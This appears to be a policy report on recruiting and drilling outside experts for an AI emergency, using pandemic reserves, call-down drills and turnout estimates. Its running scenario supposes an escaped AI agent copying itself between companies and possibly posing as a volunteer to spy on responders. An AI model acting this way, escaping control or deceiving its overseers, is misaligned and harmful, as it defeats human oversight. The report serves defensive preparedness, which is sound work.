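Retired doctors and nurses seem ideal as an emergency reserve because they are trained, many have no employer who would have to release them, and professional regulators have their names. Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2022), a record of a ministerial answer, describes how the regulators set up emergency registers of former health professionals during the pandemic. The NHS launched its Bringing Back Staff programme in March 2020.

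By July, 15,245 former health professionals had completed pre-employment checks, according to NHS figures in another answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The NHS had deployed 8,755 of them "to acute services for employment", which seems to mean it had passed them to hospitals. Only 2,140, or 14% of those who had completed the checks, were recorded as employed, across hospitals, social care, the NHS 111 telephone line and the contact-tracing service. The share of everyone who offered must have been lower, since some people will have dropped out before finishing the checks.

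The number employed later rose to a total of more than 4,000, according to NHS England's *Clinicians considering a return to the NHS*. Some of them worked as vaccinators or on clinical trials. The total is about a quarter of the 15,245, or less if more people passed the checks after July.

Some of the three-quarters of volunteers who did not take up posts were still willing to work. The NHS acknowledges that it could not always match people's preferences with its needs. In the South West of England, some 1,600 returners had passed the checks and waited for months, but were still "ready to deploy" without a post in August 2020, according to NHS South, Central and West, which provided staffing support there.

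This was partly because the national programme could recruit people but could not make a hospital take them. Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2020) records the health minister Helen Whately telling MPs in May, two months into the programme, that the final decision lay with the employer. She also said there was no average figure for how long volunteers' checks and deployment took.

Hospitals may also have had good reasons to turn down volunteers. A retired surgeon might be at high risk from the virus, or want only telephone work when the hospital needed intensive care nurses. The published totals do not separate these cases from slow administration, so they are a poor guide to which problem to fix first.

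Returners were easier to use when somebody had a specific job for them. The NHS suspended certain assessments of patients' long-term care needs for six months, leaving 38,484 to complete. NHS Midlands and Lancashire recruited returners through the programme and trained them to help clear the backlog remotely, so they did not need places on wards. The backlog also shows that when employers suspend ordinary work to release people, much of it still has to be done afterwards.

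### CanCOVID

The Canadian case comes closest to sending an emergency call to everyone on a research mailing list. Canada's Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer, proposed a national network to help researchers work together and respond rapidly. It launched with the University of Toronto as CanCOVID (Government of Canada, *CanCOVID Network*). The launch took eight days in March 2020, and the network attracted more than 2,300 experts in the following month, according to Research Money's *CanCOVID model could transform how research responds to future crises*.

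The network was easy to join. It welcomed graduate students, patients and people from industry as well as professors, according to CanCOVID. Members talked on Slack, a workplace messaging service whose maker donated three months of use (Western News, *network rallies researchers to combat pandemic*, 2020). This open arrangement was a good way to spread information, but it meant that the membership figure counted people who wanted to take part, regardless of their skills or how much time they had.

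CanCOVID later claimed more than 2,500 members and over 500 "credible resources" in its *AAAS Virtual Booth*. Some of those resources may have helped officials a great deal, but there seems to be no public record of how many members the government consulted, how fast they replied or what changed as a result. A small secretariat and a few active researchers could have produced most of the output.

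The federal government did have specific needs. Western News gives the example of an official who wants to know, almost at once, how many COVID-19 vaccines Canadian researchers are exploring. A well-run network could answer that in an afternoon, because someone in it probably knows. Summarising all the evidence on a treatment takes a team several days, and the government paid a separate group, led by John Lavis of McMaster University, C$1 million to do that work. The Government of Canada's *COVID-19 Evidence Network* (2021) describes the group's job as preparing evidence summaries rapidly and keeping them up to date.

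So Canada had a large volunteer network and still paid a smaller team for work it needed on time. CanCOVID's main purpose was to connect people, so this does not mean it failed. But if a government sent the example call to 2,500 Slack members, it would probably get dozens of offers to help, and someone would then have to work out which volunteers could trace a rented cloud machine.

CanCOVID also wound down when its funding agreement with the government ended, according to its *Evaluation Survey*. Its website stayed up without updates, but CanCOVID told members in the survey that Slack would not remain available. The Slack accounts would have been the most useful part to keep for a call list.

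### What health workers say they would do

Researchers have often asked health workers whether they would report for duty in an emergency, but the answers vary too much to safely apply any single percentage to other groups. Aoyagi, Beck and colleagues (2015), in *Healthcare workers' willingness to work during an influenza pandemic*, found 43 suitable studies and planned to combine their results into one estimate. They decided against it because 99.2% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the studies, such as the people surveyed and the questions asked, rather than chance.

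The same people may be more willing to work in one type of emergency than another. *Emergency Healthcare Providers’ Perceptions of Preparedness and Willingness to Work during Disasters* reports a survey of mostly nurses and other emergency staff. Of the 334 people who responded, 213 finished the questionnaire. About 62% of those who finished said they would work unconditionally during a flood, compared with 53% during a seasonal influenza outbreak. There was no type of emergency in which everyone was willing to work. The researchers excluded the 121 people who stopped partway, so the true figures would be lower if those people were less willing to work.

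*Health care workers and disaster preparedness* found that hospital and other health staff who cared for an elderly relative were less likely to be willing to report for work, with 0.58 times the odds of other staff. If 80% of staff without such duties were willing, about 70% of those with them would be. Older workers were more willing, while clinical and non-clinical staff did not clearly differ.

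Surveys like these also miss people who don't respond. For *Local public health workers' perceptions toward responding to an influenza pandemic*, researchers surveyed staff at three American health departments and compared the respondents with the full staff. Age and gender matched well, but technical and support staff were slightly over-represented, which may have made overall willingness look a little low. A survey of AI grant holders should include the same check, because the people who answer a government email about emergencies are probably the most likely to answer an emergency call.

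Santinha, Forte and Gomes (2022), in *Willingness to Work during Public Health Emergencies*, reviewed 150 articles from 30 years and found that researchers tend to study whichever threat is in the news. But stated willingness is not the same as attendance. A nurse who says "yes" in a survey may have to stay home with her children because their school has closed, while another who says "no" may come in because colleagues are struggling.

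The NHS figures are more valuable because they record behaviour, but they don't measure willingness alone. Employment depended on the hospital's decision as well as the volunteer's, so the 14% employed by July 2020 is a poor guide to how many would have come if every hospital had said yes. To find out whether AI researchers would come, a planner needs to record their answers separately from what employers and the government do next.

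Some reasons for staying at home, such as the risk of infecting family, would matter less in an AI emergency, because tracing an escaped agent from a laptop does not usually carry that risk. Caring duties would matter just as much, particularly for someone asked on a Friday evening to work 60 hours a week for a fortnight.

### How far the pandemic resembles an AI emergency

None of the four cases shows strangers starting useful work within 72 hours. If the specialists in the example call started as quickly as the first supercomputing project did, they would begin nine days after the Friday evening call, almost a week late. CanCOVID took eight days just to open its network. People might have moved faster in 2020 under a stricter deadline, although they already thought they were hurrying.

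The systems were much faster once they were running. The supercomputing reviewers could approve a project and find it a machine in a day, and RAMP's reviewers often took one or two days. Setting up the rules, contacts and software took the first week. Losing a week at the start is tolerable in a pandemic that lasts two years, but an AI agent that copies itself between companies could spread a long way in that time.

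Because the pandemic lasted so long, other slow responses were still worthwhile. JUNIPER was useful even though it formed in the pandemic's tenth month, and NHS returners who missed the first wave could help with vaccination. But a specialist who became available three weeks after the example call would probably be too late to help.

A short emergency would be easier on researchers in one respect, because much of the harm that Sherratt and colleagues describe came from months of pressure. More researchers could manage two hard weeks, and a university that would refuse to release a lecturer for a year might agree to a fortnight. Universities are therefore more likely to release staff than the pandemic alone would suggest, if the government can reach the right person at the university in time.

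On the other hand, the pandemic stopped a lot of ordinary work. Campuses closed, computing centres postponed other projects, and employers knew there was an emergency. During the example call, lectures would go on as usual, and a head of department might not have heard about the agent. The government might be unable to explain why it needed someone so urgently.

Secrecy would make the work harder. Pandemic scientists published much of their work, so thousands of outsiders could check new studies for mistakes. Even then, some data was restricted, and British public health officials and universities had to arrange data-sharing agreements quickly. In an AI emergency, the most important evidence could be a company's unreleased model, its monitoring records and details of weaknesses that attackers could exploit. A call to thousands of volunteers on Slack would be a poor way to handle such evidence.

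Employers' interests would also be different in an AI emergency. IBM, Google and Microsoft had nothing to do with the origin of the virus, so they could lend computers during the pandemic without investigating themselves. An AI company might have built the escaped agent, or be busy with an incident of its own, as OpenAI and Irregular both were in July 2026. The best modellers were also the most overworked during the pandemic, but their employers were not potential culprits.

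Even vetting volunteers could be harder in AI, which has no professional register like the one a hospital can use to check a retired nurse. An AI agent that can send email and open accounts might also pose as a volunteer to find out what the responders know.

The willingness to help seems likely to carry over to AI safety researchers, even if the speed does not. More than 2,000 individuals and teams answered the Royal Society, although most had never worked on epidemics and would get little credit for it. AI safety researchers have already chosen to work on the danger that the government would be calling about. At least some of them will also drop other work when asked, as the METR and Redwood researchers did when they investigated OpenAI's agents in August. A British or American government that announced a serious AI emergency would very likely receive hundreds of offers.

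But those offers would come mainly from people with general skills, as they did in 2020, when the British government received more emails from volunteers than it could read but was still short of experienced epidemic modellers. In the example call, hundreds of machine learning engineers might likewise offer to help without filling the scarcest specialties. With so much goodwill, some specialists would probably say yes, but it would help to have someone else ready to sort the replies.

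The American supercomputing effort shows how hard it is to arrange this afterwards. Officials want to turn it into a permanent reserve, and NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists a pilot office for it. In August 2024, more than four years after the consortium's launch, 20 experts, mostly from government agencies, met to rehearse how the reserve might respond to a gas leak and a volcanic eruption. Six of them had filled in the questionnaire that the organisers sent beforehand about each agency's resources and powers. Cohen and Patel (2024), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, concluded that agencies still lacked the legal authority to take part.

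## Estimating and testing how many experts would come

The organisers of the pandemic networks learned how many people would come only when they called them. A government preparing for an AI emergency could estimate the number beforehand and check the estimate with drills. Plausible guesses suggest that the NIST AI Consortium would supply about 19 of the 20 people in the example call, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from one to 36. A few days of phone calls would narrow that range considerably.

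### From members to responders

The expected number of responders is the number of named people multiplied by the share who pass each of the other five tests:

responders = named × skilled × reachable × eligible × released × willing

Each share is calculated only among the people who passed the earlier tests. The "released" share, for example, is the share of skilled, reachable and eligible people whose employers would release them. It may well be lower than the share for all members, because in a crisis employers especially want to keep their most skilled people.

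It is easy to miscalculate how many people would come. The Medical Reserve Corps is an American network of volunteers for public health emergencies, and Vermont sends its volunteers practice requests every quarter. The Vermont Department of Health's *# of Medical Reserve Corps (MRC) volunteers* reports that about two-thirds reply and that one-third of those who reply are available. The department concludes that 1,000 volunteers would supply more than 350 people, but two-thirds of 1,000 is 667, and a third of that is 222. The department's figure is closer to a third of the whole list, so the department may have forgotten to exclude people who don't reply.

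The table applies the formula to the NIST consortium. Only the number of organisations (280, NIST's count in May 2026) comes from a source. The other values are guesses, although the 15% for skill is close to the one in six founding members that plausibly employ people who work hands-on with frontier models. The last column shows how the final number changes when one assumption varies across its range and the others stay fixed.

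| Step | Assumption | People left | Plausible range | Final number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 280 | | 190 to 280 | 13 to 19 |
| Named | 4 per organisation | 1,120 | 2 to 8 | 9 to 38 |
| Skilled | 15% | 168 | 5% to 30% | 6 to 38 |
| Reachable | 80% | 134 | 50% to 95% | 12 to 22 |
| Eligible | 70% | 94 | 40% to 90% | 11 to 24 |
| Released | 40% | 38 | 10% to 70% | 5 to 33 |
| Willing | 50% | 19 | 25% to 80% | 9 to 30 |

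The 70% eligibility rate applies only if nobody needs a security clearance. If the work requires one, and one in five of the 19 people holds it, about 4 remain.

Halving any of the shares halves the result, so the most uncertain shares matter most. These are release, where the top of the range is seven times the bottom, and skill, where it is six times. Reachability matters much less, unless the call comes at night. A planner with a week to spare should therefore spend most of it finding out what the named people can do and whether their employers would release them.

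All six guesses could also be wrong at once. If each guess's range has a nine-in-ten chance of containing the true value, and the errors are unrelated, the final number would probably be between 1 and 36, with a median of about 7. The median is lower than 19 because most of the guesses have more room to be too high than too low.

Medical volunteers provide a rough check on the estimate of 19 responders, which is 11% of the 168 skilled people. *Mississippi Medical Reserve Corps* reports that about 15% of the state's surveyed volunteers said they would be available and able to deploy within 24 hours. At that rate, 25 of the 168 would respond, and at Vermont's rate of 22%, 37 would. But those volunteers had signed up to be called and the consortium's members have not, so it makes sense to assume a lower rate for the consortium, even with 72 hours to respond.

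With an expected turnout of 19, the government would have only about a four in ten chance of getting at least 20 experts, assuming the estimate is exactly right and everyone decides independently. Under the same assumptions, it would need an expected turnout of about 28 to be 95% sure of getting at least 20.

The odds are worse for scarce specialties. If one in ten of the skilled people understands how several AI agents interact, the expected number of responders with that specialty is about two, and the chance of filling all three places is about 30%.

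### The British and Canadian schemes

UK AISI has named the 80 projects funded by its Systemic Safety Grants and the Alignment Project. If each project has three named people, that makes 240. If 30% of them have the right skills, 72 are left. That share is higher than the consortium's because grant holders do the research themselves. The number falls to 58 if 80% are reachable, 35 if 60% of those are eligible, 17 if half of those are released, and 9 if half of those are willing. The eligible share is lower than in the American estimate because the winners of Alignment Project grants work in eight countries. The estimate is generous in one respect, because many of the grants have probably ended and some of the people will have moved.

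The three CIFAR projects closest to the example call have about 14 people. If 80% of them could be reached, 70% of those were eligible, half of those were released and half of those were willing, about 2 would come. If the government also called the four relevant teams whose first-round grants should have ended, and they were still intact, the total would be about 4.

Different guesses would change these numbers a good deal, but neither scheme is likely to fill the 20 places alone. Even if half of the British grant holders had the right skills, the expected number of experts would be only about 14.

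### Why the estimates can mislead

The three estimates add up to about 30 people, which would seem to be enough if nobody were counted twice. But some people, such as Yoshua Bengio, belong to more than one network, and if an agent were spreading between countries, the three governments would all call on them at once. A planner should merge the lists by person before adding up the estimates.

A single list can also contain duplicates. NIST's February 2024 member list includes Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, twice, under B and H. It also has two entries each for the University of Oklahoma and the University at Buffalo. Each university's entries are for separate institutes, which could supply different people, but the same legal department might well decide whether any of them could go.

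A more serious problem is that the formula treats each person's answer as independent, when employers decide for many people at once. An average release rate of 40% could mean that employers release 70% of the people in half of all emergencies and 10% in the other half. The consortium would then supply about 33 people or about 5, and almost never the 19 in the table. The low figure would tend to come in the worst emergencies, when every company is checking its own systems.

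An incident at a large AI company would also occupy or disqualify many of the best experts, and several employers can have incidents at once. Narayan (2026) told the British parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the summer's agent incidents included ones reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI.

About 14 of the 25 hands-on, non-university organisations in the NIST consortium train large models. If the government could use people only from the other 11, and skilled people were spread evenly across the organisations, the eligible share would fall from 70% to at most 44% and the expected number from 19 to about 12. Both figures would be lower if the large companies had named more people than the small ones, which seems likely.

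AI companies have started to plan for a catastrophe, but the planning described publicly has little to do with lending staff. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies think the most likely catastrophe is a cyberattack that cuts off services such as banking or power. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. OpenAI told Curi that its teams also run preparedness exercises covering a range of scenarios. A government could ask to join one to find out which engineers OpenAI expects to need itself.

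### Drills that replace guesses with measurements

In a call-out drill, organizers contact the people on a list, often without warning. The two basic forms are contact tests, which record who answers, and availability tests, which record who could start work. Organizers use tabletop exercises and trial deployments to study other questions about the same emergency.

| Exercise | What happens | What it measures | What it misses |
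|---|---|---|---|
| Contact test | Officials ring or message people and note who answers | Whether people are reachable | Whether they could come |
| Availability test | Officials describe an emergency and ask who could start, and when | What people say about eligibility, release and willingness | Whether they would do as they say |
| Tabletop exercise | Participants talk through a scenario in a room | Who would decide what, and what they would need to know | Whether anyone would come at short notice |
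| Trial deployment | A few experts start work on a practice problem | Delays, access and skill | How many would come in a real emergency |

American health departments have years of experience with the first two, known as call-down drills. *Operational Assessments for SNS Readiness* (Chan, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) is a manual for departments that would hand out medicines from the national stockpile. Nobody on the list should know about the drill in advance, because its purpose is to find out how many people are unavailable on an ordinary day. The officials who would make the calls in a real emergency should make them in the drill, using the same equipment. They read from a script to explain that this is a drill, ask whether the person could report to a certain place by a certain time, and make clear that nobody has to go anywhere.

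An evaluator who takes no part in the calling then calculates two percentages of the whole list, including people who don't answer. The acknowledgement percentage is the share who confirm receiving the message, and the assembly percentage is the share who could report in time. Chan and colleagues count a busy signal, a voicemail greeting, a wrong number or a colleague picking up the phone as no answer. They also recommend recording when half and three-quarters of the acknowledgements have arrived, because one very late reply can distort the total time.

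The drill needs a firm deadline. The State of Connecticut's *Call Down Drill Form* warns against artificially extending a drill to improve the response rate. In the example call, a researcher who replied on Wednesday to a message sent on Friday evening would count as a failure, even if they were keen to help.

In a version for AI experts, the caller would also ask whether the person could start within 72 hours and stay for two weeks, who at their employer would have to agree, which AI companies they own shares in or take money from, and whether they hold a clearance. If each call took five minutes, calling all 168 skilled people in the NIST illustration would take one official 14 hours, or two days' work.

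### What the answers would show

The time of day can greatly affect how many people respond. Before the 2024 Paris Olympics, hospital staff tested an alert system that used a messaging app. *Ciltius, Altius, Fortius! Our Olympic games* reports that more than 80% responded in daytime tests but only 3% at night, because the others had their phones on silent. At a 3% response rate, about five of the 168 skilled people would respond.

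That would be disastrous for a hospital expecting casualties within the hour. But in the example call, most people whose phones were silent would be using them again by Saturday morning, so the government would lose one night of its three days. A good drill would therefore record how many people had answered after one hour, 12 hours and 24 hours. Comparing these counts would show whether the government needs a way to wake people up.

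In 2008 and 2009, 72 American metropolitan areas had to run drills for distributing emergency medicines. *Results of Medical Countermeasure Drills* (Jones, Neff and colleagues, 2012) analysed them. Most took place at easier times, on Mondays and Wednesdays during working hours. The 287 rounds of calls to staff during working hours took a median of one hour, and the 136 at other times took a median of 55 minutes. So health departments can call a list quickly at any time, but completing the calls doesn't mean that a high share of staff responded.

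Outdated contact lists are a problem even for organisations that handle emergencies every week. *When disaster strikes* covers 64 Norwegian centres that provide urgent primary care. Of these, 39 said they updated their phone lists every three months or whenever new staff joined, and only 11 had plans for recalling staff that allowed for losing the internet or mobile networks. An AI agent that disrupted cloud services might also disrupt the messaging app a government uses to call its experts, so at least one drill should do without that app.

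A small drill gives a rough estimate of the response rate. Suppose NIST calls 60 people at random and 18 answer, a rate of 30%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate than the usual formula for small samples, gives a 95% interval of roughly 20% to 43%. If the 60 come from a list of only 168, the interval narrows to about 22% to 40%, because NIST has called more than a third of the list.

NIST would still know after one evening that it needed better phone numbers or a much longer list. In the illustration, replacing the guess that 80% could be reached with the measured 30% would reduce the expected number of responders from 19 to 7. Even 43%, the top of the wider interval, would give only 10.

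Testing whether employers would release their staff requires calling more employers, not just more people. If the 60 people worked for 15 employers and each employer gave the same answer for all its staff, the drill would produce only 15 independent answers. If 5 of the 15 employers agreed, the 95% interval would run from about 15% to 58%. Calling one person at each of 60 employers would be better, if the list has that many.

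For lists of more than 500 people, Chan and colleagues suggest a random sample of about 250. If software isn't available, they suggest dividing the length of the list by 250, rounding down, and taking every person at that interval. For a list of 1,120 names, this means every fourth person. But if the list has exactly four names for each organisation, always in the same order, every fourth name might be the principal investigator, or the most junior member of the team, so the planner should shuffle the list first. The group of 168 skilled people is small enough to include everyone.

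Calling everyone on the list removes sampling error, but the result still depends on the date. Half the experts might be traveling during a big machine learning conference. Two or three drills a year, at different times, would show how much availability varies.

### Stated and actual availability

An availability test relies on people to predict their own behaviour. A sample message from Maryland Responds, the state's medical volunteer programme, asks people to reply "as if the emergency were real" and assures them that they will not have to deploy. The assurance is fair to the volunteers, but it also means that a researcher might say yes without having asked their university.

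The caller could check part of the answer by phoning the expert's manager too. A manager who agrees in a quiet week may still refuse in a crisis. A refusal is more useful, because an employer that won't release someone even in theory is unlikely to do so when its own systems are under attack.

Drills can also underestimate the response. *Report on the El Paso Mass Casualty Incident Hospital Response* covers 16 departments of one hospital, to which 132 extra staff came after a mass shooting in El Paso, Texas. Half of the departments reported that some people had come without a specific call. People who had ignored a drill might likewise respond to news of a serious AI emergency. But the hospital staff already knew the building and had permission to work there, whereas an AI researcher who turned up uninvited would still need access to the agent's records.

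### The AI crisis exercises of 2025 and 2026

Governments and research organisations held several AI crisis exercises in 2025 and 2026, but none seems to have included an unannounced call to outside experts. Some involved only people playing ministers or officials, and others included outsiders invited to a scheduled event.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario about rogue AI agents. The participants acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to the President. According to the full report by RAND, a research organisation, they discussed courses of action that their "staffs" had presented. The scenario therefore supplied the analysis that the specialists in the example call would have to produce.

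Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France came closer to the problem. RAND Europe developed them with UK AISI and Mila, the Montreal AI institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members while criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the players could not reliably assess the model themselves and had to depend on its developer's account. Independent technical capacity was one of their priorities afterwards. This is good evidence that a government would want outside evaluators, though it doesn't show whether any would come.

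*Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) reports that 14 senior cybersecurity executives, from companies including OpenAI, Google and CrowdStrike, spent half a day at the Pentagon in April 2026 considering how to defend Army networks against an enemy using AI. About 15 chief executives had attended an earlier exercise in September 2025. Such people could be very useful because they have the authority to release staff. But these were planned meetings, and the Army wanted ideas about products and tools it could adopt, so the executives' attendance shows little about who would work through a weekend in an emergency.

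The same applies to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), which describes a simulation held alongside a symposium in Washington. It also applies to the older exercises in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts from government and industry attended the first, a four-hour exercise in a Microsoft building in June 2024.

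The organiser could easily combine such an exercise with a drill. When the players decide they need someone who understands how copies of an agent coordinate, the organiser could ring the first suitable person on the real list. If nobody answered, the players would have to continue without one. The officials would learn more from that than from being told in the scenario that experts were on their way.

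In May 2026, NIST and US CAISI held a workshop on AI incidents with speakers from industry and civil society. Raunak and Cihon proposed starting with two pieces of work, one on attacks against AI systems and the other on the misuse and malfunction of those systems. The workshop's attendees would be a suitable group for a short contact test, which would cost almost nothing and could show how quickly American officials could reconvene them.

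### Trial deployments

In a trial deployment, a small group of experts starts work. UK AISI, for example, could call six people from its grant lists and ask them to spend a day examining the records of its own July testing incident. The institute already knows what the agents did in that incident, so it could check the experts' findings as well as their speed.

The most useful measurements would be of how long each step takes. Vermont's health department measures how long the people assigned to six leadership roles take to report for immediate duty in an emergency. For AI experts, the organiser should also record when the employer agreed, when the paperwork was complete, when each person had a working account, and when somebody produced a finding the institute could use. If six experts arrived within 24 hours but waited four days for access to the records, recruiting more would not help much.

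A trial would probably overestimate how many experts would come, because the people who agree to take part are likely to be the keenest. The organiser could reduce this bias by choosing the six at random and reporting how many refused. Six people are still too few to estimate a response rate. If all six came, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 61% to 100%. Employers will also find one planned day easier to spare than a fortnight, so even a high turnout would not show that experts could come for two weeks.

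A trial can reveal failures in the work itself. From January to June 2026, actors playing patients with avian influenza made 73 unannounced visits to health facilities in New Jersey, New York and the US Virgin Islands. Staff screened the patient for symptoms in 68 of the visits, according to *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness*, but the clinician wore all the recommended protective equipment in only 17. The clinicians were at work and willing to treat the patient, so phoning to ask whether they were available would not have revealed the problem.

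## Turning members and grantees into a standing reserve

A drill shows how many people would come in an emergency, but getting more of them to come requires commitments in advance. These can range from permission to phone someone at night to a signed agreement with pay and training. The simpler steps would help a good deal, because many people in these networks have never been asked. Getting employers to release staff is harder and usually takes a signed agreement and some money.

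The table compares four options for a pool of 60 people, or three for each place in the example call. The costs are rough guesses based on $200,000 a year for an official and $200 an hour for an expert. They exclude the $480,000 the call itself would cost.

| Option | Tests it helps with | Yearly cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact list with consent | Named, skilled, reachable | $100,000 | The list goes out of date |
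| Emergency clause in grants and CRADA amendments | The same, plus released in part | $150,000 | The clause ends with the grant |
| Paid retainers | The same, plus eligible and willing | $750,000 | Several clients call the same people at once |
| Formal reserve | All six | $2.7 million | Nobody activates it, or its members never train together |

### A contact list with consent

NIST, CIFAR and UK AISI could each start by emailing the people they already know to ask whether they want to be on an emergency list, which of the eight specialties they have, and what number they answer at night. The email would also include the drill questions about employers, financial ties and clearances. An official working half-time could keep 60 entries current and run two drills a year. At least one copy of the list should be on paper, in case the agent cuts off the cloud service that holds it.

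This would cost less than the largest Systemic Safety grants, and there seems to be no good reason not to do it. But a researcher who ticks "yes" has not committed her university to anything, and nobody has agreed to pay her.

Lists of reserve experts also go out of date. In the 1950s the United States set up the National Defense Executive Reserve, which recruited business executives and trained them to take government posts in a national emergency. It still formally existed after the Cold War but appears to have been dormant for years, and there seems to be no recent count of its members. Executives retire and change jobs, and officials have little reason to maintain a list that nobody uses. A list of AI researchers would probably go out of date faster, since many are on grants of a year or two.

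### An emergency clause in grants and memberships

A government can add a short clause to agreements it already plans to sign. In plain words, it might read: "In an AI emergency, we may ask the people named in this agreement for help. Your organisation will answer within 12 hours. Anyone who helps may pause their project for up to two weeks, and we will extend its deadlines and pay the extra costs." The organisation would have to answer but could decline.

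Britain could do this most easily. The DSIT grant agreement already lets the department change the funded work, so it mainly needs an exception to the rule that delays weekend emails until Monday. The Canadian government would have to amend its agreement with CIFAR, which would then have to pass the clause on to universities. NIST cannot pay members under a CRADA, so its clause would have to refer to a separate contract with rates already filled in. NIST recently asked every member to accept an amendment and could presumably do so again, but that process took months.

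For federal contracts, the Institute for Law & AI report recommends a similar clause. As an even quicker first step, it recommends identifying the AI security experts who already work for the government under existing contracts. These people have clearances and working accounts. One contracting expert consulted for the report said that contracts often allow agencies to redirect such staff, so an agency might find its first few responders among them.

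Emergency duties could put off good applicants. Some academics want to keep their distance from the government, and a researcher who is on call for a ministry may find it awkward to criticise that ministry's AI policy. There seems to be no good evidence on how many people would be deterred. The Alignment Project had far more applicants than awards, so it could lose many of them and still make all its awards, but the most independent-minded applicants might be the most likely to be deterred.

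The funder can avoid most of this by making the clause optional, offering it only after deciding who gets a grant, and hiding the answers from anyone who scores later applications. An optional clause would produce fewer names, but the people who signed it would be more likely to come. UK AISI could try this in its next academic grant scheme and count how many grantees sign.

### Paid retainers

O'Brien and colleagues recommend "zero-hour" contracts, under which experts get their clearances and building passes in advance, keep their normal jobs, and bill the government only for the hours they work in a crisis. FEMA, the US disaster agency, already signs some contracts for goods and services before disasters happen. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest framework contracts with several companies, which would compete for each urgent task. These contracts usually take months to set up, so the government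 would have to start well before it needed anyone.

A zero-hour contract is cheap because it pays nothing for being available, but this also gives experts little reason to keep a phone on at night. With a retainer of $10,000 a year, the government would have some right to expect an answer and could stop paying anyone who missed two drills. For 60 people, this would cost $600,000 a year. A first Top Secret clearance costs the government more than $5,000, so clearing all 60 would add at least $300,000, although not every year. Experts who are not US citizens would still need work that requires no clearance.

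The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is the best working example of a retainer, although it retains companies rather than individuals. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it under the *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025). *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it has 47 private providers and €36 million from a programme covering 2025 to 2027. Each provider has passed a check on who controls it. According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, providers can spend unused time helping users prepare for incidents, so the money is not wasted in a year with few incidents.

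Call-outs have been few so far. ENISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) records support for four incidents in 2025, three of them under an older programme that the Reserve was replacing. The two programmes also delivered 129 preparatory services, such as penetration tests and exercises. Users rated the incident support 5 out of 5, which is encouraging but is based on very few cases.

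ENISA does not name the one incident the Reserve handled, but it was probably in Moldova. Pup's *How the EU Rewrote its Cyber Diplomacy Playbook in Moldova’s 2025 Elections* describes how the EU deployed the Reserve for the first time, ahead of the country's September vote. It is hard to tell how much the team achieved. On election day, an attack still forced the authorities to block a hosting platform, which took about 4,000 websites offline.

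ENISA used an exceptional purchasing procedure for Moldova and Ukraine because its normal rules were too slow, particularly since it also had to check who controlled each provider. An AI reserve could face the same delay if a request came from a country or agency that its contracts did not cover, so the contracts should list every likely user.

ENISA also has trouble keeping the people who run the scheme. Most are on temporary contracts at grades too junior to attract senior experts, and the agency spends a lot of time training replacements. An AI reserve would depend heavily on a few officials who know whom to call, so those officials should have permanent jobs.

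Security companies of this kind could fill the places that the research networks leave empty, especially the five for finding rented machines and shutting down copies. A government could retain two or three of them for that work and use its grant lists to find evaluators and specialists in how agents interact. It should ask each company who else retains it, because if an agent spread between organizations, all of the company's clients would need help at the same time.

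### A formal reserve

A formal reserve has its own office, which recruits members, trains them and calls them out. *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes one among its six recommendations:

1. Agencies should list the AI security experts they already employ, with their skills and clearances.
2. The government should set up a National AI Reserve Corps.
3. Agencies should make more use of contracts, including emergency clauses and zero-hour arrangements.
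4. Congress should create a special power to hire AI security experts in a crisis, or open an existing staff-loan scheme to for-profit companies.
5. Agencies should speed up security clearances and apply more consistent standards, including on past drug use.
6. Agencies should get better at technical hiring, partly by recruiting people who understand the field.

O'Brien and colleagues think only the reserve corps might be enough on its own. Its members would be "special government employees", a status that allows up to 130 days of government work a year alongside an outside job. They would get their clearances before any crisis and train together perhaps twice a year, possibly around big AI conferences that many of them would attend anyway. The training matters because, according to former officials, civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion over who is in charge. The office could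 also set up accounts and computers in advance, which normally takes a few weeks.

The authors compare four possible homes for the corps. The White House has prestige, but a new administration might drop the programme. The Department of Energy has great technical depth, but emergency response is not its main job. The Department of Homeland Security responds to emergencies, but several researchers at frontier AI companies said they would be less likely to join a programme it ran. NIST has US CAISI, which understands the subject but is small and has little experience of crises. As a compromise, NIST could recruit and train the members, and CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, could run the duty desk.

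The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, has a related proposal. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) calls for a Tech Force Reserve whose members would have the same part-time status and 130-day limit. Congress would give the Pentagon $100 million to cover pay and clearances in a pilot. The reserve's main purpose is to help the government adopt AI, so the pilot would need an emergency role and members with the right specialties before they could answer the example call.

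Low federal pay is less of an obstacle to recruiting experts for two weeks than for a career. The main federal pay scale stops at $195,200, according to Mahmood, while the median software engineer at leading AI companies earns more than $500,000. Over two weeks, the gap is about $12,000 per person, or $235,000 for a team of 20. Employers could close it by continuing to pay their employees' salaries, which the special status generally allows.

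There is no public sign that the US government has adopted either reserve. The US Tech Force, which the government announced in December 2025, places fellows in agencies for one or two years. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, so plenty of technical people will at least consider government work. Former fellows would be good recruits for a reserve because they would already know how an agency operates.

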